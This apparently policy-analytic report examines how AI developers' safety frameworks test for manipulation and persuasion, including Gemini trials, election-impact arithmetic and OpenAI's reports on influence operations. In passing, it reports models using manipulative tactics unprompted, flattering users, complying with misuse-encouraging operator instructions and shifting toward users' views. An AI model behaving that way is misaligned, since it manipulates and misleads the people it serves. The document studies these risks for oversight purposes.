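| Public policy | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both models beat the cards, and the manipulative one did best | Both models beat the cards | No clear difference | Both models beat the cards |
| Health | The model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards | The manipulative model beat the other two groups | No clear difference | No clear difference |

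On a literal reading of "beliefs and behavior", the model passed that part of the test in policy and finance but not in health. The health result is less reassuring than it looks, because the control group's cards worked unusually well there, which made the model look weaker by comparison. The researchers had presented these cards as reviews by focus groups, which people may have trusted more than the investment analysts and search results on the other cards.

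An AI judge looked for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies by the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of those by the other model, although the two were about equally successful at changing people's minds about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people distrust their surroundings were associated with more. These associations are tentative because the researchers did not correct for the number of relationships they checked.

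This creates a problem for a *manipulation* level. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it records every change of mind, including those the model caused with facts. To show that a model had reached the level as written, a tester would have to establish that manipulative tactics caused the changes.

The control group is also a weak baseline for measuring "additional" harm. A swindler without AI would phone people rather than hand out cards, but the trials include no human persuader for comparison. They may therefore overstate how much generative AI adds, although they also don't account for how much cheaper it makes each conversation.

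Results varied by country on every measure in all three subjects. Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, the participants in India were more likely to commit to action even though their opinions strengthened less. A trial in one country is therefore weak evidence about a product used worldwide.

### How close Gemini is to the level

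Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro before its release in November 2025 and concluded that it had not reached the manipulation level or come near the alert threshold. The trial behind that conclusion was much smaller than the programme Akbulut and colleagues later described. Of its 610 participants, all in the UK, 421 talked with a model instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards.

Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the cards on most measures. The company found no statistically significant difference between the two models, but a trial of this size could easily miss one. Even if 421 people had talked with each model and around 40% of them had changed their minds, the trial would have reliably detected only a gap of about 9 percentage points or more. The result shows only that the new model was not dramatically better at persuasion, though readers might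 take the report's summary, "no significant uplift", to mean more than that.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when testers encouraged it to and when they only asked it to help a simulated user make a decision. Google DeepMind saw no sign that this made the model more effective, and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and look into further safeguards. The increase did not count towards the level because the level concerns successful misuse. The change in unprompted behaviour may be the more worrying result for a product with a very large audience.

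Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and overtly harmful replies were rare. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request to persuade, without any jailbreak, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Both findings could be true if the outside testers mostly asked for harmful content directly. GPT-4o, for example, had earlier refused to help with crimes that it would encourage someone else to commit.

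Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model's willingness to argue for nearly anything on request does not matter until the model reaches the manipulation level. The company would then have to show that its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable degree, and that willingness would make this harder to show.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, which collects the company's full safety reports, listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report, though its model cards also summarise results. The most detailed public evidence on how close Gemini is to the manipulation level is therefore about a model from 2025.

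### What other developers have written

Other developers have also begun to list manipulation, in at least some cases because of legal duties. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that the company covers harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet California's law on frontier AI and other requirements. Anthropic keeps that framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it considers best practice whether or not the law requires it. OpenAI separates its two frameworks in much the same way.

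Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets a capability threshold for manipulation alongside its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sorted risks into malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) named harmful manipulation as a separate domain, citing the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

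In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote a joint framework in 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's report on applying it, treats persuasion and manipulation as one of seven critical risk areas. The laboratory chose these areas by considering where people would use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which ability would make it possible.

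| Developer | Form in which the risk appears | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk category with tiers, in a compliance framework | California's law and other regulation |
| Microsoft | One of five capability thresholds, in its main framework | Part of its management of national-security and large-scale risks |
| xAI | A named risk domain, in its main framework | The EU's code of practice |
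| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | One of seven risk areas, under the name "persuasion and manipulation" | Analysis of settings, sources of threat and abilities |

Because they use two documents, Anthropic and OpenAI could each stop assessing manipulation if the law changed, without editing the policy they present as their own view of the most serious risks. The GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomed Google DeepMind's decision to keep one framework for both legal compliance and its own safety policy. A company with a single document could still drop the category, but it would have to do so publicly, in its main safety policy, as OpenAI did in 2025.

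A developer can list the risk without having a useful test for it. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI warns that a model with superhuman skill at manipulation could power huge disinformation campaigns or damage a society's ability to know what is true. xAI tested for this with MakeMeSay, the codeword game from OpenAI's old persuasion tests, using a small model, Grok 3 Mini, as the target. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI called the test particularly simple and concluded that the model's persuasive abilities posed no significant risk.

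OpenAI's deep research was also poor at the game but did very well at written argument. This suggests that the game does not measure persuasion in general, so failing an easy version is not good evidence of safety. xAI reported no trial with people and no human score for comparison.

Other sections of the same document contain results that are more informative about manipulation. Under loss of control, xAI measured how often its models flatter users or go along with their delusions. Grok 4.20 endorsed users' delusions in 2% of test scenarios, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.20 had also become better at following its operators' instructions, including bad ones. When testers replaced those instructions with ones that encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, twice the rate of Grok 4. That figure would matter much more than the codeword game to an insurer that wanted a chatbot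 to talk patients out of surgery.

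## Accounting for harm that accumulates across conversations and models

Developers apply their thresholds to one model at a time. If a new version of Gemini reaches none of the framework's capability levels, Google DeepMind treats the risk of releasing it as acceptable. This approach suits biological weapons, where one model and one attacker could be enough for a disaster. Harm from persuasion may instead build up through small changes in millions of people, over many months and across several companies' products, each of which could pass its developer's test.

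Google DeepMind's allowance for similar models that rivals have already released makes the problem worse. If five companies sell equally persuasive chatbots, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change little, because users would move to the other four. No company then has to account for their combined effect.

### A sum with 150 million voters

Consider an election with 150 million voters. The net effect of chatbots on the result is

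net votes gained = voters × share who discuss the election with a chatbot × share of those who switch sides × (share of switches towards one side − share towards the other)

If 30 million people, or 20% of voters, discuss the election with a chatbot and one in 200 of them changes their vote as a result, 150,000 votes change. If the changes split evenly between two candidates, neither gains. If they split 60 to 40, one candidate gains 90,000 votes and loses 60,000, a net gain of 30,000. The other candidate has a net loss of 30,000, so the gap between them changes by 60,000.

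The 20% figure is invented and probably too high for now. In October 2026, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, and that 40% of them wanted suggestions on how to vote. The true reach may be somewhat larger than 8%, because people who ask a chatbot about taxes might not think of this as election information. The table keeps the switching rate at one in 200 and varies the reach.

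| Share of voters who discuss the election with a chatbot | Votes that change | Net gain if they split 50 to 50 | Net gain if they split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 60,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 20% | 150,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 375,000 | 0 | 75,000 |

Even 30,000 votes would rarely matter if they were spread evenly. Across the 435 US House districts, they come to about 69 votes per district. They would matter in a very close national race, or if concentrated in a few places.

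If the 30 million people were divided equally among five chatbots, each changing votes 60 to 40 in favour of one side, each chatbot would produce a net gain of 6,000 votes. If all five favour the same candidate, that candidate's net gain is 30,000 votes, but if three favour one candidate and two favour the other, it is only 6,000. A developer that tested its own chatbot would get the same result in both cases. It could learn which way its chatbot leans, but not whether its rivals' chatbots lean the same way or how many voters will use any of them.

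### Whether chatbots lean the same way

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with a model from one of six companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models had no instructions to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals on a subject such as tax or voting reform, and a control group discussed travel. On US political issues, 44% of those who discussed policy said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. The shifts were smaller than in trials where models had instructions to persuade.

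The researchers found no significant difference between the six models' effects on opinion after correcting for the number of topics tested. Participants rated the models very differently. They scored GPT-5 below the others on most measures of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable it was, yet it changed their opinions about as much. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

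Chatbots that all move opinions in the same direction are not necessarily doing harm, since they may all be correctly rebutting a popular false claim about a tax, for example. To tell good influence from bad, Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Across 65 proposals, the chatbots tended to move people in the same direction as deliberation had. This is reassuring about those proposals, but the researchers left out immigration and some other issues because the facts had changed since the polls.

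Chatbots can also influence people who never talk to them, by editing what others write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still slanted the posts, in largely similar ways across families, perhaps because their developers train them on much of the same internet text. The slant didn't simply favour one party. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and to every other topic except atheism.

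The researchers also modelled how such edits could spread through a social network. At each step, people combine the opinion they started with and the edited posts they read:

next opinion = *s* × original opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion in the edited posts

Here *s* measures stubbornness. Suppose everyone starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the AI pulls each post a tenth of the way towards 0.70, so a post at 0.50 reads as 0.52. If *s* is 0.2, the average opinion settles at about 0.56, a shift nearly three times the size of a single edit. If *s* is 0.5, it settles at about 0.518, a shift slightly smaller than one edit. A small slant therefore grows only among people who are easily influenced by one another. The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that everyone uses the editor. LinkedIn has since dropped its writing assistant, which was the best-known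 example.

A lean can also be specific to one product. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's feature that has Grok explain a post, and found that the explanations supported the post's view more often when the post opposed abortion than when it supported abortion rights. They traced this to a single guideline that X had given the model. The effects of rival companies' design choices could therefore cancel out, or add up if many companies made the same choice.

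### Repeated conversations and memory

Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up depends on how fast they fade. If each conversation moves someone by *d* points and a fraction *k* of the effect remains by the next one, the total approaches

*d* ÷ (1 − *k*)

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. At that rate, one conversation a month would build up to about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation, and one a week to about five times if the effect fades steadily. These estimates are probably too high, since a person who has heard an argument four times is unlikely to be moved as much by hearing it a fifth time.

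The rate at which persuasive effects fade is uncertain. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition. Five weeks later, 57% of its effect on support for immigrants remained. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was equally persuasive and its effect lasted equally long, so durability is not specific to AI.

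Longer conversations also change the chatbot's replies. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), models adopted the position of users presented as left-wing in 48% of cases at the first turn and 82% by the fifth. For users presented as radical right, the figures were 9% and 19%. If such replies change people's minds, a chatbot that agrees with one side and argues with the other would shift opinion unevenly. But the experiment measured the models' positions, not people's votes, and the four models it compared came from the open Llama and Qwen families, which most voters are unlikely to use directly.

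Memory might strengthen these effects, because months of stored conversations show which arguments a person finds convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes the evidence on personalisation as mixed, with some studies finding about 3 points of extra persuasion and others finding little or none. But giving a model a few facts about a stranger is a poor substitute for months of conversation, so these studies provide little evidence about the effect of memory.

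Chatbots' agreement and memory might mostly strengthen opinions instead of changing them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that chatbots might select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings, leaving them more confident but not better informed.

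There is some evidence that chatbots harden opinions. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, talking with a chatbot did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, although the deliberative polls had done so. Opinions spread out slightly after the conversations, but the difference from the control group could have been due to chance. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, liberal and conservative users' comments on one platform moved further apart but became more civil. If chatbots do harden opinions, the voting sum would not include this effect, because nobody would have switched sides.

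### Loss of trust in genuine information

Fake images and videos may do harm even when nobody believes them, because they give people a reason to dismiss real ones. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, considers this slow loss of trust a bigger threat than changed votes, and one that election results cannot capture. He made both points in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, published after the US midterm elections of November 2026.

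Chatbots could help people check what is real, but they are unreliable at it. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

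Chatbots from different companies can also pick up the same falsehood from the internet. In October 2026, somebody posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that both Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims. Neither model had to be good at persuasion to do this, so testing their persuasiveness would not have revealed the risk.

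These cases show that chatbots can spread falsehoods or fail to catch them, but not that people trust genuine news less as a result, which is much harder to establish.

### What elections have shown

Sceptics can point out that AI has had little visible effect on elections so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world, or more effective than human-made content. Only about 1% of the content social media users saw flagged as misleading was AI-generated. The covert campaigns that AI companies exposed seldom reached many people.

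The 2026 midterms gave sceptics more evidence. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures cited by CNA. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Talarico won his race after one of these advertisements showed him defacing a Bible.

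This is weak evidence about chatbots. Many of the advertisements were absurd, and viewers recognised them as fake, whereas a voter asking a chatbot about a candidate has chosen to listen. The results also cannot show what would have happened without the advertisements. The Democrats won by about as much as many polls predicted, but this is not useful evidence either, because polls taken after months of chatbot use would already include any influence that chatbots had.

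Chen and colleagues made a better case for the sceptics. Their chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements, and the researchers estimated that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. Persuading 30,000 voters by chatbot would therefore cost $1.4 million to $2.2 million, which many campaigns could afford, but it would be hard to get enough voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, but that the risk would grow as more people used them. Newer models are also more persuasive.

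The low use of chatbots for election questions found in the Pew survey is therefore stronger evidence for the sceptics than the election results are. Low use limits how much influence chatbots can have had, whichever way they lean.

Critics can answer that nobody would have noticed an effect as small as the one in the voting example. A net gain of 30,000 votes among 150 million is 0.02% of the total, while a typical poll has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, 150 times larger. Among the 30 million people who used a chatbot, the candidate's support would rise by 0.1 percentage points. By the standard sample size formula, a randomised trial would need about 3.9 million people per group to detect that rise, roughly fifty times the number in all the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Adjusting for how people had planned to vote might cut this by 90%, to about 390,000.

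Because small effects are hard to detect, finding no effect in an election is much stronger evidence against large effects on voting than against small ones. But the difficulty of detecting small effects doesn't show that they exist, and a developer could not reasonably withhold a model based on election results alone.

### Tools for a cumulative harm

Researchers have proposed or tried several ways of finding out what a test of a single model misses.

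| Tool | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring across products | Whether rival chatbots lean the same way or make the same errors | How many people see the answers and what they do next |
| Data access for researchers | How many people discuss politics with chatbots, and what they ask | What those people would have believed otherwise |
| Panels that follow users over time | Whether effects build up or fade over months | Very small shifts in votes |
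| Provenance labels | Where an image or video came from | The influence of a conversation |

Monitoring is already practical. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study that put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and search tools. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Anthropic, whose Claude did badly, objected that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly used an API. The researchers replied that they had compared the API with the web version and found similar results. Monitors could use the same method to compare political lean, as Hewitt and colleagues suggest for their own test.

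Reach is harder for outside researchers to measure. Jonathan Nagler of New York University used Grok data and ChatGPT conversations donated by users to estimate that between 5% and 18% of queries were political (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). Most of these were requests for facts, and far fewer were requests for a judgement such as whom to vote for. The range is wide because researchers depend on whatever data they can get. Saifuddin Ahmed called researchers' reliance on social media companies for data "problematic", and chatbot companies hold even more revealing records. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations shows that a developer can study such records without staff reading individual messages.

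Panels are the only one of the four tools suited to testing whether repeated contact matters. A developer could recruit 20,000 volunteers, switch off the chatbot's memory for a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone about their political opinions and trust in the news each month. With that many people, it could reliably detect a difference between the groups of about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. Outsiders can run surveys, but usually only the developer can change how its product works for some users. Dropout is another problem. Chen and colleagues lost about a third of their participants in five weeks.

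When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, the main collective remedy it offered was provenance labels, which record the origin and edits of a piece of media. These labels could help a newspaper prove that a photograph is genuine, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that labelling content as AI-generated had not proven effective at reducing manipulation. In the tuition experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI. People who talk to ChatGPT already know it is an AI, so a label would give them no new information.

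### Less for a developer to do, or something different

As OpenAI argued in 2025, no company can solve this problem alone, but one company can still account for a large share of it. In the voting example, a chatbot with 60% of the 30 million users and the same 60–40 lean as the others would account for 18,000 of the 30,000 net votes, while one with 2% of the users would account for 600. Responsibility based on cumulative harm would therefore fall mainly on the developers with the most users, whereas a capability threshold applies equally to popular and little-used models.

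The developer also controls the information that everyone else needs. It could publish how many people discuss elections with its chatbot, give researchers access to anonymised records, run panels, and compare its model with rivals on the same political questions. Google DeepMind accepts a similar principle for its most capable models. Its framework argues for common standards on the grounds that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them.

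Unlike a threshold, these measures would not stop a launch, which is a real weakness. A developer could add a rule that holds back any update whose political lean differs noticeably from the previous version's, but a trial with people would miss a shift as small as the one in the voting example. Scoring the model's own writing, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, is much cheaper and can reveal a small lean, because a developer can generate as many samples as it needs. The developer would still have to decide how much slant to allow without knowing how many votes, if any, it would change.

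## Relying on usage rules and influence-operation reports instead of a threshold

OpenAI's replacements for its persuasion category cannot stop a launch either. When it removed the category in April 2025, it named three: the *Model Spec* that guides its models' behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

### What the rules forbid

In April 2025, OpenAI described the *Model Spec* as prohibiting the use of its products "to manipulate political views". By October 2025, the document also included a broader principle that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. The broader wording could cover the fraudster with the fake clinic, whose manipulation is not political. It fits the flattering GPT-4o update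 poorly, because nobody was *using* that model to manipulate people. OpenAI has since reorganised the document.

OpenAI enforces the *Model Spec* mainly by training its models to follow it. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority: root rules, which no other instruction can override, then OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from users. The insurer in the earlier example, which wanted its chatbot to talk patients out of surgery, is one of these businesses, so the model should obey it unless a root or system rule forbids the instruction. A ban on manipulation therefore protects the patient only if OpenAI has made it a root or system rule. The model also has to recognise the instruction as manipulative, which is harder if the insurer merely tells it to mention cheaper treatments first.

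The training works unevenly. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably operated from China. OpenAI's models refused when one group asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but the other group apparently got batches of comments that included anti-Jewish tropes.

OpenAI described its campaigning rule in two ways on the same day. In the framework's list of changes it wrote of "prohibitions" on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, while in the announcement it wrote of "restricting" that use. A prohibition would stop a candidate from having ChatGPT draft a leaflet, and a restriction might not. Either version is hard to enforce, because a candidate, a teacher and a student might all ask for the same page about school funding. (Whether such a rule is fair to political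 speakers is a separate question.)

OpenAI described its third measure as "ongoing investigations into misuse of our products", and it has since put more people on this work around elections. On 29 October 2026, shortly before the US midterms, it opened an operations centre in San Francisco with a second team in Washington. Scores of staff worked across the two, according to Myers in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*. They examined prompts that software had flagged as attempts to create false text or images about the election. Anthropic set up an election "war room" for the first time, with analysts in three cities. Google and Meta also promised to stop people from using their AI tools to undermine confidence in the vote.

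### From a flagged prompt to a published report

A flagged prompt is weak evidence by itself that a user works for an influence operation. Suppose that 1,000 of ChatGPT's roughly one billion users do, and that software flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. It would flag 900 operators and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Investigators therefore need to find groups of accounts that behave alike and connect them with activity outside ChatGPT.

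A campaign that OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs", one of the two in its June 2026 report, shows how this works. OpenAI does not disclose what first drew its attention to the accounts, probably because future operators would then avoid it, but the requests were distinctive. Operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for short comments in English, often in bulk and with a character limit. They also asked for political cartoons about US trade policy, specifying that these show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. One user called its social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with coordinated comments.

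The accounts shared a language and a set of themes, and all used VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. OpenAI found the comments and cartoons on X, posted by apparently fake accounts that led it to others. Some of the accounts that reposted the material had also been claiming that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI says was false. Accounts from both groups once quoted the same post by an unrelated person within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted the post looked inauthentic, was created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

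OpenAI tried to identify who was behind the campaign by looking at the operators' other requests. These included risk assessments of protests, petitions, school-bullying incidents and crowd movements in Shanghai, which suggested a connection with China's public security system. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for. One of the X accounts had also posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but OpenAI considered this too little evidence to link the two operations.

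OpenAI then banned the ChatGPT accounts. X had apparently already suspended the fake accounts that quoted the post, without any help from OpenAI. OpenAI rated how far the campaign had spread using the Breakout Scale, a six-level scale associated with the Brookings Institution for assessing influence operations. It put the campaign in Category One, the lowest, because the activity stayed on a single platform. Most of the posts received little or no engagement.

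Follower counts can overstate an operation's reach. In another case, a fake news account on X had 17,000 followers, but it was created in 2014, used for three days and then left silent until 2024. OpenAI thought this was typical of an account that had been taken over and repurposed, so the followers probably had not signed up for its propaganda. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Two, which means activity on several platforms with little evidence that real people picked it up.

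OpenAI has a clear stake in the subject of its June 2026 report. One campaign accused the company of losing users' data, and the other attacked the building of data centres, for which OpenAI has been raising money. CyberScoop made this point, but also noted that OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind Americans' opposition to data centres. OpenAI's evidence is weakest for the campaign about stolen data. None of the accounts making that accusation appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the link rests on how they behaved on X.

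### What OpenAI has found since 2024

OpenAI began publishing these reports in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That total includes scams and other abuses. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* gives a figure of 30 influence operations up to October 2026. The five most recent with a rating are these:

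| Operation | Reported | What OpenAI found | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | June 2026 | Cartoons and comments on X, with almost no engagement | 1 |
| Data Center Bandwagon (China) | June 2026 | Posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, by people posing as Americans | 2 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | August 2026 | A fake think tank, with Telegram channels of 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3 (low end) |
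| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | October 2026 | Nearly 100 articles under seven invented names, in about a dozen outlets | 4 for the articles, 2 for its social media comments |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | October 2026 | A research centre in Latin America whose staff did not know who ran it | 5 |

The two October cases come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then to draft emails offering them to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. Dark Clark, the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted, aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

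The June and October cases are four categories apart, but this is poor evidence of a trend in how persuasive models are. Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork, such as reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Employees in Latin America did much of the research centre's published work themselves. The exceptions may have been disproportionately important, because they included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

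The International Burke Institute, a fake Israeli think tank, followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that an investigation of AI-written social media posts led to a much larger operation built around a website. The site's content hardly depended on AI. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, the operators had copied 34 from real academics, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site and to remove wording that would reveal them as Russian speakers.

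Writing quality does not seem to have determined how many people saw the material either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compared AI-written posts that one operation had created in the same batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably a main reason.

These findings support OpenAI's decision to remove the category. If propagandists lack audiences and credible identities, a model that writes more convincing posts will not help them much, and a test of its persuasiveness would not measure what limits them. OpenAI also said that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", which supports the view that persuasion was not "net new" under its 2025 criteria.

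However, the operations in the table spread posts, articles, documents and recordings, while the trials that found the largest effects on opinion used conversations, where a model can respond to each person's objections. OpenAI's reports therefore give little evidence about whether a propagandist could benefit from that skill, though one of its fraud cases suggests that somebody could. Scammers in Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men on social media. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and later a mix of people and automated replies pressed the men for increasingly large payments. OpenAI thought the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though it could not verify the scammers' claimed earnings.

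### What a company cannot see

Much of what OpenAI knows about the size of these operations comes from the operators, who have reasons to exaggerate. In February 2026, OpenAI described an effort by Chinese law enforcement that seemed to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. The evidence was mostly status reports that one user had edited in ChatGPT, although OpenAI found public activity that matched some of the tactics. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, CNA reported in *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

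This evidence also leaves out operators' use of other companies' products. By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding operators who used several AI models, including one group that had ChatGPT write prompts for what appeared to be another company's video generator. OpenAI observed that Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, but it cannot rule out that a different model wrote the rest.

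Refusing or banning a customer may only move the work elsewhere. The Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the Russian operation of that name, which the company had exposed in October 2024, was back a year later and also using other companies' AI tools. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* noted that the International Burke Institute's website stayed online and kept publishing after the ban.

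Open-weight models widen the gap because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, so no company sees the prompts and nobody can write a threat report from them. The Chinese effort relied partly on such models, but a persuasion threshold at OpenAI would not have stopped it either, since the models were not OpenAI's. The gap matters most when a developer is about to release an open-weight model of its own, because it will have no accounts to ban afterwards and a test before release is its last chance to act. For the risks it still tracks, OpenAI's framework lists releasing a model's weights as a change that can call for new tests.

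A count of disrupted networks does not measure how many escaped. OpenAI's published total of 40 by October 2025 would be the same whether it had caught half of about 80 networks abusing its models or a tenth of about 400. The total could also rise because misuse had increased, investigators had improved, or OpenAI had decided to publish more.

Discovery can also take a long time. The earliest article by Bogus Bylines dates from July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI reported the operation. The Burke Institute's operators registered their website 18 months before the ban. Operators could have started using ChatGPT after those dates, which would explain some of the delay. Still, many models are their developer's best for less than 15 months, so a report may arrive after the company has replaced the model involved.

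Even a company that sees everything operators write on its service can't see what readers come to believe. The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, which can give odd results at its highest levels. In May 2026, a fake recording featured an employee of Bolivia's state water company claiming that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper article relaying NBC News reporting. Politicians' reactions contributed to Dark Clark's Category Five rating. A prompt denial may have left hardly anyone believing the recording, but it would still count as evidence of impact.

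The scale would also underrate persuasion that happens in private conversations. If a chatbot talked 10,000 people out of voting, one at a time, no post would spread and no politician would comment, so even if investigators found the operation, they would rate it at the bottom of the scale.

### Comparing the two

A threshold and a threat report answer different questions. The comparison below assumes a persuasion threshold that a developer enforces, with trials on volunteers.

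| | Capability threshold | Influence-operation report |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Before release, and again when a model becomes more capable | After release, sometimes more than a year after the operation began |
| **Actor covered** | Anyone who might direct the model, including someone who steals it | Customers whom the company has caught on its own service |
| **Evidence** | Changes in volunteers' opinions or behaviour | Prompts, account records, public posts and engagement with them |
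| **Consequence** | Can delay a release or require safeguards | Account bans, and warnings to platforms and authorities |
| **Who can check** | Outside researchers can run similar trials on the released model, but usually not on a version that rarely refuses | Outsiders can inspect websites and posts, but not prompts or account records |

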